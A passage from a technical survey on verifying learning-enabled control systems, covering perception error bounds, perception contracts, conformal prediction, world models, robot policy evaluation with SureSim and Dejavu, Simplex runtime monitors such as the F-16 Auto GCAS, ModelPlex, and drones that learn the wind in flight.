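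The published rates and steering rules are enough to work out the first two steps by hand. An aircraft that is centred and heading straight needs no correction, but wrong estimates make the controller turn it 39% of the time, and to the right 27% of the time. After a right turn, the chance of a second one is about 3.7%, and in the model two right turns in a row exceed the heading limit. The chance of exceeding it within two steps is therefore about 1%. This figure is high partly because the model divides heading into only three bands.

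Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that rejects an image when the network's internal values match patterns associated with large errors. The system then takes another picture, and aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard rejected 18% of the images and raised heading accuracy from 70% to 76%, which lowered the computed chance of failure.

The result is a probability instead of a yes or no, and it holds only if the images are representative and their distribution never changes. A table built from bright images would be badly wrong at dusk. The Markov chain also treats errors in successive images as independent. At an error rate of 30.4%, five wrong "left" readings in a row would then have a probability of 0.26%. But if glare lasting five images causes the errors, the probability could be close to 30%. The guard has the same problem, since ten pictures taken in the same glare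 may all fail.

Confusions that never occurred in the data are a smaller concern. None of the 629 images from the far right of the taxiway produced an estimate on the left, so the rate of this error is at most 0.5% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals to account for limited data, but they left out such unobserved confusions and could not analyze more than four steps within two hours.

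### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies, for each true state, the set of estimates that the controller can tolerate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions on a chosen set of safe states:

- Conformance: in every state in the safe set, and in every environment covered, the network's estimate belongs to the contract's set for that state.
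- Correctness: from every state in the safe set, any estimate that the contract allows leads the controller to an action that keeps the system in the safe set.

Correctness involves only the controller and the vehicle's motion, so ordinary verification tools can prove it. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) proves that the system is safe if correctness and conformance both hold and the motion model covers the real motion. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues also point out that nobody can prove conformance, because there is no formal account of which images belong to which state. Engineers have to test it instead, in places where other instruments measure the true position.

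Suppose the aircraft is p metres from the centreline, the network reports p + e, and at each step the controller removes a fraction k of the reported offset, with k between 0 and 1:

p' = p − k(p + e) = (1 − k)p − ke.

If the contract requires |e| to be at most E, then |p'| is at most (1 − k)|p| + kE. Subtracting E from both sides gives

|p'| − E ≤ (1 − k)(|p| − E).

So an aircraft within E of the centreline stays within E, and any excess beyond E shrinks by at least the fraction k at every step. With k = 0.25 and E = 0.5 metres, an aircraft that starts 4 metres from the line is within 0.7 metres of it after ten steps. The bound can't be tighter than E, because if every estimate is 0.5 metres too far left, the aircraft settles 0.5 metres to the right of the line, where the network's estimate is zero.

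Suppose one image violates the contract. The aircraft is 0.5 metres right of the line, and glare makes the network report 9.5 metres left, an error of 10 metres. The controller steers right, and the aircraft ends up 2.9 metres from the line, outside the guaranteed 0.5 metres but still on the taxiway. It returns towards the line if the next images satisfy the contract, but if glare keeps causing the same error, the aircraft leaves the taxiway after six such images. A controller with k = 0.9 corrects real offsets faster, but a single image like this would put the aircraft 9 metres from the line, off the taxiway.

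An engineer could plan for such images with a weaker contract. If any ten successive images include at most one error above 0.5 metres, and that error is no more than 10 metres, the aircraft with k = 0.25 stays within about 3.1 metres. But this contract also needs evidence, and lasting glare would violate it.

The tolerable error also varies with the state. With k = 0.25 and a limit of 8 metres, an aircraft on the centreline stays on the taxiway even if the estimate is off by 32 metres. At the edge, it stays on only if the network understates the offset by no more than 8 metres. The tolerable error depends on the choice of safe set too. Astorga and colleagues first required a car to move closer to the centre of its lane at every step. No real network can satisfy this near the centre, where a tiny error puts the estimate on the wrong side of the line, so they dropped the requirement there.

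In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) built an early form of contract for a lane-keeping car and a farm robot. They used simulated images to fit a typical estimate for each state, made the set of permitted estimates around it as large as safety allowed, and then checked how often the network's estimates fell inside that set. The rate was low in parts of the state space and exceeded 90% in some conditions, though even at 90%, one image in ten could violate the contract.

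Miao and colleagues later used a contract in reverse, to find every true state that could have produced a given estimate, and had the controller act on the riskiest one. In simulated driving, this prevented accidents in 33 of 45 scenarios that had been unsafe. Similar violations probably caused the other 12 failures. Miao and colleagues suggest that the set of possible states, which they had learned from data, did not always include the true one. Acting on the riskiest state added only 2.8% to the average completion time.

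| Analysis | What stands in for the camera | Result | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Generated images, which the network then processes | The aircraft stays on the runway and reaches the centre within 16 seconds, from small heading errors | Images that the generator can't produce |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | Measured error rates | A probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far | Scenes unlike the test images, and errors that persist |
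| Perception contracts | A set of allowed estimates for each state | Safety as long as every estimate is in its set | Any image that violates the contract |

Contracts can also show where a system should not operate. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses them to find the range of environmental conditions in which a vision-based landing system remains stable. According to Nautilus, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada has tested the approach for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier.

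### Error bounds from recorded data

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019), by Dean, Matni and colleagues, gives one way to obtain E. It assumes that the engineer knows how the vehicle moves and treats the learned network as a sensor with a bounded error. The bound grows with distance from the states in the training data, so the controller has to keep the vehicle near those states.

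Suppose that all training images for the loop above come from the centreline, where the error is at most 0.3 metres, and that this bound grows by 0.4 metres for each metre from the centreline. The offset then settles within 0.3 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5 metres. If the bound grew by 1 metre per metre or more, the argument would fail, because the permitted error would always exceed the offset to be corrected. Dean, Matni and colleagues believe theirs was the first guarantee of this kind for a vision-based control system. Its weak point is the assumed growth rate, because a shadow across the taxiway can make the error jump between neighbouring positions. Miao and colleagues also note that the guarantee relies on a linear model of the vehicle.

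Conformal prediction does not assume smoothness. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic method. The engineer collects a calibration set of N errors, recorded in situations where the true state is known, and sorts them from smallest to largest. The error at rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, is a bound that a new error exceeds with probability at most α. With 99 errors and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error.

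The method works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, as with the random floors in the section on mobile robots. This requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from any single distribution are exchangeable.

A closed loop violates this assumption in two ways. Successive errors depend on each other, because each estimate affects where the aircraft goes and therefore the next image. The calibration data may also come from different positions than the aircraft reaches in use, for example if a pilot kept it near the centreline while recording the data. In the data of Păsăreanu and colleagues, TaxiNet put 84% of the images from the centre in the correct position band, but only 25% of those from the far left. In use, an error can carry the aircraft to positions where the network is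 less accurate, and the errors there may exceed the bound far more often than 5% of the time.

Recording only the largest error of each run, as in the section on mobile robots, solves the first problem. With 19 runs, the largest of these errors bounds the error throughout a new run with 95% probability.

Calibrating on whole runs doesn't solve the second problem. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026), which uses this method, assumes that the calibration runs and the future run come from the same closed-loop process. An engineer who uses the bound to design a more cautious controller changes that process and, strictly speaking, has to record new calibration runs.

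A single error bound for all states is also looser than necessary in some of them, because errors vary by state and are larger, for example, when speed blurs the image. Geng, Waite and colleagues therefore divide the state space into regions, each with its own bound, and use these bounds in a reachability analysis. On a small racing car with a laser scanner and a simulated car with a camera, their method gave much smaller reachable sets than one that adjusts the bounds over time.

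The probability in a conformal guarantee is an average, like the success rate of the cart on the oily floor, so if 5% of days are foggy, a 95% bound could fail on every foggy day. Some conformal methods adjust the bound during operation as conditions change, but they need a way to measure the true error.

### Learned world models as cameras

Since 2025, researchers have replaced GANs with world models, networks that predict what the camera would show. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) object that a GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning. Engineers therefore choose wide ranges for them, and the verification has to cover images the camera would never take. The paper's world model has no latent variables and produces exactly one image per state.

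In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) reply that using one image per state leaves out the variation that makes the problem hard. They keep latent variables but give each a physical meaning, such as lighting, so an engineer can state which conditions a proof covers. On held-out runway images, their model was more accurate than the generators of Katz and colleagues, even with far fewer parameters.

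They also verified a simulated car that has to brake for an obstacle, dividing the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Using an existing GAN to generate grey camera images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. An earlier verifier had left 38% of the cells undecided. Using their own world model to generate colour images, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498, but had not yet resolved the other 1,825.

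The complete result therefore applies to the GAN, the less realistic camera model. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, the GAN's images scored 0.45 against held-out frames and the colour world model's scored 0.82. The proofs about the GAN are sound, but with a real camera the aircraft may well crash in some of the 6,536 "safe" cells.

### The camera model's own gap

A generative camera model has its own sim-to-real gap, so a proof that uses one still depends on an unproved link to reality. The runway proof depends on two such links, because the generator imitates a flight simulator, which imitates a real runway. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces, and that they trained and tested it only on simulated frames.

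One response is to train the world model so that the controller reacts to a generated image much as it does to the real one, even if the pixels differ. Geng, Li and colleagues did this, then compared runs using the original camera images with runs using generated ones from 20 starting states. The average difference was below 1% of the state range on three simple benchmarks and 4.5% on a braking task. Their proofs do not yet include this difference as a safety margin. If they used the largest deviation in 20 comparable runs as the margin, it would cover the deviation in a new run with an average probability of 20/21, or about 95%.

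Another approach is to avoid using a learned image generator. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) computes bounds on how an image changes when the view shifts geometrically, and proves that they contain every such image. This removes the doubt about what a generator has learned, but the bounds do not cover glare or wet tarmac, which are not geometric transformations.

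A camera model can also be useful without a proof, because engineers can check each failure it predicts on the real machine. Akinwande and colleagues cite a study in which failures found in a world model carried over to real robots.

Bounding the estimate's error directly seems the better choice for a guarantee where engineers can measure true positions, because it needs no model of the images and they can take the measurements with the real camera. An image generator is more useful for finding dangerous combinations of position and lighting that nobody has photographed. In both cases, someone has to check the result where the aircraft will operate. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) makes this check a separate step after the proof.

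For TaxiNet, that would mean taxiing an aircraft with precise positioning equipment at the airport in question, in different weather and at different times of day, and recording how often the estimates violate the contract.

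## Robot manipulation policies judged from simulation and a few real trials

Researchers usually test a robot arm's policy in 20 to 40 physical trials, because someone has to reset the scene and record the result each time. If 14 of 20 trials succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 46% to 88%. A simulator can easily run thousands of trials, but its success rate may be wrong by an unknown amount. Two recent methods use simulation and still give a guarantee about the physical robot. SureSim corrects the simulator's average with a small number of matched physical trials, and Dejavu tests a simulation-trained policy on recordings of an older policy.

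### Ranking policies without predicting their success rates

Many developers only want to know which of several policies is best. To help answer this, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of two common robot setups. They tuned the simulated joints until recorded commands produced the same motions as on the real robots, put photographs of the real background behind the simulated scene, and copied the textures of real objects. For six policies on three tasks, the correlation between simulated and real success rates averaged 0.92, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship.

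Simulated success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still differ greatly from them. Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 60% and 30% of real trials, but in 45%, 30% and 15% of simulated ones. The correlation is 1, yet every simulated rate is half the real one. SIMPLER had such gaps. In a version that averages over randomized scenes, one policy succeeded at opening and closing drawers in 32% of simulated trials, compared with 87% of real ones. Li and colleagues say they aim to compare policies correctly, not to reproduce each policy's behaviour exactly.

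A correlation found for one group of policies may also not hold for the next. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five newer vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which act on camera images and written instructions. Across 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials, SIMPLER's correlation with the real results averaged 0.40, compared with 0.79 for REALM, a newer benchmark. The robot and tasks were different too, and each real success rate came from at most 45 trials, so the newer policies may not be the only reason for the drop. Training the policies briefly on simulated demonstrations before the simulated test raised REALM's correlation to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulated test was worse at identifying which scene changes harm a policy most.

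### Correcting the simulated average

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, compute a confidence interval for a single policy's average score on the physical robot. Their method, SureSim, uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. Astronomers can use it when a program classifies a huge number of galaxy images and people check a small sample. In SureSim, the simulator makes the predictions:

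1. Draw n + N situations at random from those the robot should handle, such as an object in a certain position, and simulate the policy in all of them.
2. Choose n of these situations at random and run the policy in them on the physical robot.
3. In each of the n pairs, subtract the simulated score from the real one. The average difference estimates the simulator's bias.
4. Add this average difference to the average of all the simulated scores.

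estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

Suppose the policy succeeds in 76% of 2,000 simulated situations. In the 60 paired situations, it succeeds 48 times in simulation (80%) and 42 times on the robot (70%). Subtracting this gap of 10 percentage points from 76% gives an estimate of 66%. The physical trials alone would give 70%, but the simulation results indicate that these 60 situations were slightly easier than average, so the estimate is lower.

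The simulated scores cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is inaccurate. Badithela and colleagues compute the confidence interval with a method that is valid for any number of trials and assumes only that the scores fall within known limits.

### A robot arm and 120 objects

The researchers tested two policies on a Franka Panda arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph and took more than 2,100 additional simulated objects from an existing collection. One policy, a diffusion policy, had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model they had fine-tuned on seven objects. Scores ranged from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. Each experiment used 60 paired trials, and the researchers repeated the analysis with 100 random selections of the real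 data.

| Policy | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

Adding 700 simulated objects reduced the width of the diffusion policy's 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulation eventually stops helping because the estimate of the simulator's bias still comes from 60 pairs. When the researchers reused objects to get up to 50,000 simulated results for π0, SureSim's interval stopped narrowing within the first 5,000.

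In the last row, π0 averaged 0.98 on the physical robot, so it failed rarely, and the simulator did not predict those failures. Subtracting the simulator's scores only added noise. This is a problem for safety testing because a policy that is nearly good enough to deploy also fails rarely.

### How well the simulator has to predict individual trials

The variances explain these results. With unlimited simulation, the only uncertainty left is in the average difference, which has a variance of Var(real − simulated)/n. Physical trials alone have a variance of Var(real)/n. If real and simulated scores both have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, then

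Var(real − simulated) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2(1 − ρ)σ².

The corrected estimate has a per-trial variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only if the correlation ρ is above 0.5. The number of trials needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so the share of trials saved is 1 − 2(1 − ρ) = 2ρ − 1. A correlation of 0.625 would save a quarter of the trials. With no correlation, the corrected estimate would need twice as many physical trials as an estimate without simulation.

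This correlation is between the outcomes of individual trials. It is much harder to achieve than SIMPLER's correlation between the average success rates of policies, because a simulator can get every policy's average right without predicting which trials will fail.

For π0 with four starting positions, the formula predicts a saving of 18%, but the measured variances imply 35%. The simulated scores varied less than the real ones, probably because each simulated score was an average over 20 slightly shifted starting positions. The actual saving was between 18% and 35%, presumably because the interval must also allow for differences anywhere from −1 to 1, twice the range of the scores.

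An engineer can also multiply the simulated scores by a factor before using them. The best factor reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²)σ², so even a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number of trials needed by a quarter. But the engineer has to estimate this factor from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues tested a method of this kind on artificial data with a known average, and its intervals missed that average too often in some settings with a lot of simulated data.

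In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain from prediction-powered inference on a grasping task. For the policy π0.5, three sets of 20 physical trials gave success rates between 55% and 75%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. The correction reduced the standard deviation to 2.6 points and moved one estimate from 55% to 66%, close to the 65% measured in a larger sample. But simulation and reality agreed in only 41 of the 60 pairs, a correlation of about 0.32. At that correlation, the simple correction should slightly increase the standard deviation, from 10 points for physical trials alone to about 12. The close agreement between the three corrected estimates may therefore be largely due to chance.

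### Testing a policy before it runs on the robot

SureSim requires physical trials of the new policy. In the SIMPLER study, operators stopped one drawer test after two trials because the policy might have damaged the robot. Dejavu, the reweighting method of Tangri and Calliess from the first section, needs only recorded runs of a safe older policy.

Suppose the old policy grips an object firmly 20% of the time and gently otherwise, and the new policy grips firmly 50% of the time. A firm grip breaks the object one time in ten, and a gentle grip never does. A thousand recorded runs of the old policy contain about 200 firm grips and 20 broken objects. The new policy is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as likely to grip firmly, so each breakage counts 2.5 times. The weighted total is 50 in 1,000, or 5%, which is the new policy's true breakage rate.

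For a run with many decisions, the weight is the product of these ratios up to the moment the cost occurs. The method needs no model of the robot or its surroundings, because the world responds to a given action in the same way under both policies, so the probabilities of its responses cancel in the ratio.

The weights can become very large. If the new policy is 1.25 times as likely as the old one to make each of 20 recorded choices, the run has a weight of about 87 and may dominate the average. Tangri and Calliess therefore penalise the new policy during training for departing from the old policy, and cap the weights, at about 2.7 in their experiments.

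### A bound that holds whenever the test stops

Engineers want to check the result as recordings arrive and stop as soon as the new policy passes. An ordinary 95% bound doesn't allow this, because each check is another chance for it to be wrong. Dejavu uses an anytime-valid bound, which holds at every sample size simultaneously. SureSim computes its intervals from a similar betting argument.

Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, and an engineer wants to rule out an average cost of 0.5 or more. The engineer starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets before each run that its cost will be low. The run multiplies the capital by

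1 + λ(0.5 − cost),

where λ is the size of the bet. If the average cost really is 0.5 or more, the capital can't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Reaching 20 therefore rules out such an average with 95% confidence, whenever it happens. With λ = 1, nine runs that each cost 0.1 are enough, because 1.4⁹ is about 20.7. If the costs are simply 0 for success and 1 for failure, betting the maximum on a series of successes gives exactly the zero-failure rule from the first section.

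Developers also update policies repeatedly. With a 1% error probability per test, the summed error bound would reach 100% after 100 tests. Dejavu instead divides a fixed error budget among an endless series of tests. In the simplest version, successive tests receive 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on of the budget. These fractions equal 1 − 1/2, 1/2 − 1/3, 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, so their sum never exceeds 1.

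The data a test needs grow only with the logarithm of 1 divided by its permitted error. With the 7.5% error budget that Tangri and Calliess use, the hundredth test would need roughly 3.6 times as many runs as the first, other things being equal. Dejavu reduces this increase. When a new policy passes its test, Dejavu passes that test's share of the error budget on to later tests. If the policy is safe, the test made no error, so its share is still available. If the policy is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later errors do not count against it again. When a policy fails its test, Dejavu reuses the recordings for the next test.

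### Three tasks with optimistic simulators

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, each with a second simulator in place of the real environment. They deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic. For example, the "real" motors were 10 to 30% stronger than the simulated ones, which makes a runner more likely to exceed its speed limit.

| Task | What costs 1 point | Limit on expected total cost | Recorded steps used, in millions | Average capped weight |
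|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity: run forward | Each step above 3.21 m/s | 5 | 9.57 | 0.80 |
| PointGoal: reach a target | Each step in a hazard region | 8 | 8.65 | 0.92 |
| IcyLake: cross a 4 × 4 grid | Each visit to an icy tile | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Later costs count slightly less in these totals. Dejavu guarantees at most a 10% chance that any deployed policy exceeds the limit, made up of the 7.5% budget and 2.5% for an initial check of the starting policy. It met this guarantee on all three tasks, across 20 training runs per task. An earlier off-policy test, high-confidence policy improvement, also stayed safe but hardly improved its policies with similar amounts of data. A method that trained directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward but frequently exceeded the limits.

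Dejavu's test uses no simulated data, so its guarantee holds even when the simulator is poor, though the test may need more recorded runs. If the simulator is optimistic, the policy's real cost is higher than predicted, and therefore closer to the limit or above it. When the margin below the limit is small, the test needs about four times as many runs each time the margin halves. If the policy is above the limit, more data will not help, and the robot keeps its old policy unless the test makes an error that its guarantee allows. Dejavu used at least 8,000 recorded runs per task on average, which is realistic for a fleet in daily service but not for one laboratory robot.

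### What the guarantees assume

Both methods assume the trials are independent draws from a fixed set of conditions. SureSim also assumes its additional simulated objects come from the same population as the real ones, although Badithela and colleagues took them from a different collection. They argue the two sets of simulated scores look similar, but in the experiment with four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.77 on the additional ones. If the additional objects are harder, the estimate of π0's real score is up to 5 percentage points too low.

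Dejavu needs a safe starting policy, which may not exist for a new kind of robot. The old policy must also sometimes take every action the new one might take. If it never grips firmly, for example, the recordings contain no evidence about firm grips.

The proof assumes that no weight reaches the cap, because capping a weight makes costs look lower than they are. If none had, the average capped weight would be 1, but it was below 1 in all three tasks, and 0.80 on HalfCheetahVelocity. If it was that low at every step, the test could in the worst case have understated the expected cost by about 20 points, four times the limit. The actual error was probably far smaller, since most steps had zero cost. Still, the experiments support the method more strongly than the proof does here.

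The environment must also stay the same. If the gripper pads wear smooth, for example, the recordings no longer reflect how the robot behaves. Tangri and Calliess leave changing environments, and machines that run continuously without resets, to future work.

### Averages and rare disasters

A bound on an average can allow a rare disaster. Suppose a policy gets 1 penalty point for dropping a cup and 1,000 for crushing a finger, and the limit is an average of 1 point per run. A policy that never drops a cup but crushes a finger once in 1,000 runs meets the limit. SureSim's scores have a similar limitation, because a robot that misses an object and one that smashes it both score 0.

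Engineers could score each run 1 if it crushes a finger and 0 otherwise, so that the average score is the probability of an injury. But showing that this probability is below one in a million would take about three million recorded runs without an injury, even if the old and new policies behaved identically.

Simulation does not remove this requirement from SureSim either. Every real failure happens in a situation where the simulated robot either fails too or succeeds, so

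P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure where the simulation succeeds).

More simulation can reduce uncertainty about the probability of simulated failure, but only paired trials provide evidence about failures that the simulator misses. If none of sixty pairs contains such a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of these failures is still 4.9%.

Researchers who test self-driving cars have estimated the probability of rare crashes with far fewer runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur on real roads and then reweighting the results. Badithela and colleagues point out that these estimates can still be biased, because it is difficult to model how often each situation actually occurs.

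## Runtime monitors and adaptation in aircraft and drones whose dynamics change

Dejavu's test of a robot policy is valid only while the environment stays the same, but aircraft get lighter as they burn fuel, brakes wear and the wind changes. Engineers can handle such changes by adding a monitor that switches to a simpler controller while that controller can still keep the aircraft safe, as in the F-16 fighter. They can also let the controller keep updating its estimate of the dynamics, as in drones that learn the effects of wind while they fly.

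### A trusted backup and a switch that acts early

The standard monitor design is the Simplex architecture. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its parts:

- The primary controller does the ordinary work. It may be a neural network or a human pilot, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
- The backup controller performs one simple action that keeps the machine safe, such as braking.
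- The monitor predicts whether the backup could still keep the machine safe if it took over later.
- The switch gives control to the backup if waiting any longer would be too late.

The safety proof covers only the monitor, the switch and the backup, so engineers can replace the primary controller without repeating it.

The recoverable set contains every state from which the backup can keep the machine safe from then on. A car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not crashed yet, but it is outside this set. For the braking cart, the recoverable set is the invariant set from the first section. With the weakest permitted braking, 0.8 m/s², a cart moving at 2 m/s must be more than 2.5 metres from the wall to be in the set.

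The monitor has to switch earlier than that because of delays. Suppose the sensor reading is up to 0.2 seconds old, the monitor's next check is 0.1 seconds away, and the brakes take 0.1 seconds to engage. In the worst case, 0.4 seconds pass between the reading and the braking, and the untrusted controller may accelerate at 1 m/s² the whole time. With a total delay τ, a maximum acceleration a and a minimum braking deceleration b, the monitor can safely wait for the next check only if

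distance > vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)² / 2b.

At 2 m/s, the cart may travel 0.88 metres before the brakes engage. By then it is moving at 2.4 m/s and needs another 3.6 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch to the backup 4.48 metres from the wall. An engineer who forgot the sensing delay would calculate 3.45 metres, and the cart could hit the wall at 1.3 m/s even though the backup, the brakes and the primary controller all behaved as the engineer assumed.

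Engineers can work out the cart's recoverable set in advance, but doing so for an aircraft over mountains is too complicated. The aircraft's monitor instead simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and checks whether the simulated path is safe, so this check has its own sim-to-real gap.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness over Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet (5.2 km) to below 8,000 feet (2.4 km) in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

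Auto GCAS is a Simplex design in which the pilot is the primary controller. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a NASA presentation from 2009, sets out the calculation:

1. The computer scans a stored digital map of the terrain ahead and reduces it to a two-dimensional profile, keeping only the greatest height at each distance.
2. It predicts the path of a recovery. The aircraft first continues as before for a short delay, then rolls to wings level, pulls up at 5 g and climbs.
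3. If this path meets the terrain profile plus a safety buffer, the autopilot takes over and flies the manoeuvre.
4. It returns control once the aircraft is going to clear the terrain.

The prediction uses the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust, so it can account for expected changes such as burnt fuel or dropped bombs, but it has no input for a bent wing.

Timing is the hardest part of the design. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and started to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not bother a pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

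Suppose an F-16 dives at 200 m/s and 30 degrees over flat ground, losing 100 metres of height per second. If the delay and roll take a second, it loses 100 metres before the pull-up and about 140 metres during it. The recovery must start above 240 metres to be safe and below 390 metres to avoid annoying the pilot. The combined errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted manoeuvre must stay within that 150-metre margin. If the aircraft managed only 4 g, it would lose about 45 metres more, nearly a third of the margin.

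Engineers designed the test plan to measure these errors separately. They simulated every run first and collected flight data where the simulation was poor. The first dives left at least 4 seconds of reaction time, and later ones left at least 1.5 seconds. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that the project included more than 2,000 automatic recoveries and that engineers later adjusted the trajectory predictions and altitude buffers to increase protection and reduce nuisance activations.

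The system entered service in late 2014. According to Air Force Magazine, it first saved a pilot during a steep strafing attack, split seconds before impact. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says that more than 600 US Air Force F-16s carry the system and credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), the head of the company's Israeli division said it had saved at least that many pilots and aircraft when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system.

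These totals show that the system works in real emergencies, but they don't give its failure rate, because they leave out any crashes it failed to prevent. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. Even if the system had never failed in service, twelve saves would rule out only failure rates above 22% at 95% confidence. Supporting the 98% figure at that confidence would take 149 successes in a row. There were many more recoveries in tests, but engineers planned them and the pilots were conscious.

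By design, the system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack is too high, or when a subsystem it needs has failed. The pilot can also switch it off. It can't avoid a new mast that is missing from the map.

### A monitor derived from the proof

A monitor is itself software that relies on a model, and Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker". One answer is ModelPlex, a method Mitsch and Platzer published in 2016. It derives the monitor from the safety proof, so the monitor also comes with a proof of correctness.

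ModelPlex starts from a proof that every run of a model satisfies the specification, according to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018). The model is a loop in which each pass consists of a control decision followed by physical motion. ModelPlex uses logical rules to turn the condition "some pass through the loop leads from this observation to the next one" into arithmetic that a computer can check during operation.

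For the braking cart, suppose the model allows any constant deceleration b from 0.8 to 1.2 m/s² during a step of 0.1 seconds. The new speed v' and distance d' fit the model if some permitted b gives

v' = v − 0.1b and d' = d − 0.1v + 0.005b.

Eliminating b leaves a test that uses only measured values:

0.08 ≤ v − v' ≤ 0.12 and d' = d − 0.05(v + v').

A drop from 2.00 to 1.90 m/s fits the model if the distance also matches, but a drop to only 1.95 m/s does not, which reveals the oily floor.

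If the starting conditions hold and every step passes ModelPlex's check, the observed run is also a run of the model, so the proof applies to it. This avoids relying on the unprovable claim from the first section that the model contains every behaviour of the plant. The conformance tests for robot arms check recorded runs before the machine goes into service, while ModelPlex checks the run in progress. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) contrasts ModelPlex with Simplex monitors, which check whether the control is safe but not whether the machine still fits the model.

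The guarantees that remain after a failed test depend on what failed. If the primary controller proposes a command that the proof does not allow, the computer can reject it before it reaches the brakes. The cart is still in a state the model covers, and the backup keeps it safe as long as the floor behaves as modelled.

If the motion fails the test, the physical deviation has already happened, and the proof covers the run only up to the last successful test. Suppose the cart starts braking on oil 3 metres from the wall. When the test fails 0.1 seconds later, the cart has 2.8 metres left but needs 3.8 metres to stop, so it crashes even though the alarm is correct. A short brake test 6 metres from the wall, like the one that helps a policy with memory, would have left enough room.

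Sensor noise also weakens the test. If each speed reading may be wrong by 0.01 m/s, the monitor has to accept measured drops from 0.06 to 0.14 m/s, or it would reject some steps that fit the model. A floor that allows only 0.6 m/s² of braking could then pass. Comparing readings a full second apart would detect this, but the cart travels almost 2 metres in that time.

### Drones that learn the wind in flight

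Pulling up or braking doesn't help a drone that has to stay on its path in a gust. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) has the controller learn the effect of the wind during the flight. The method relies on the observation that the air forces in different winds have a common structure, and that a few numbers capture the rest:

air force ≈ φ(state of the drone) × a.

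Here φ is a neural network that outputs a set of basic force patterns, and a is a list of coefficients that mix them. The researchers trained φ on 12 minutes of flight data from several winds. They also trained a second network to identify the wind from the output of φ, and trained φ to prevent this, so that the information about the particular wind had to go into a. In flight, φ stays fixed and the controller updates only a, using both the drone's deviation from its path and the error in the predicted force. These updates are fast because the force is linear in a.

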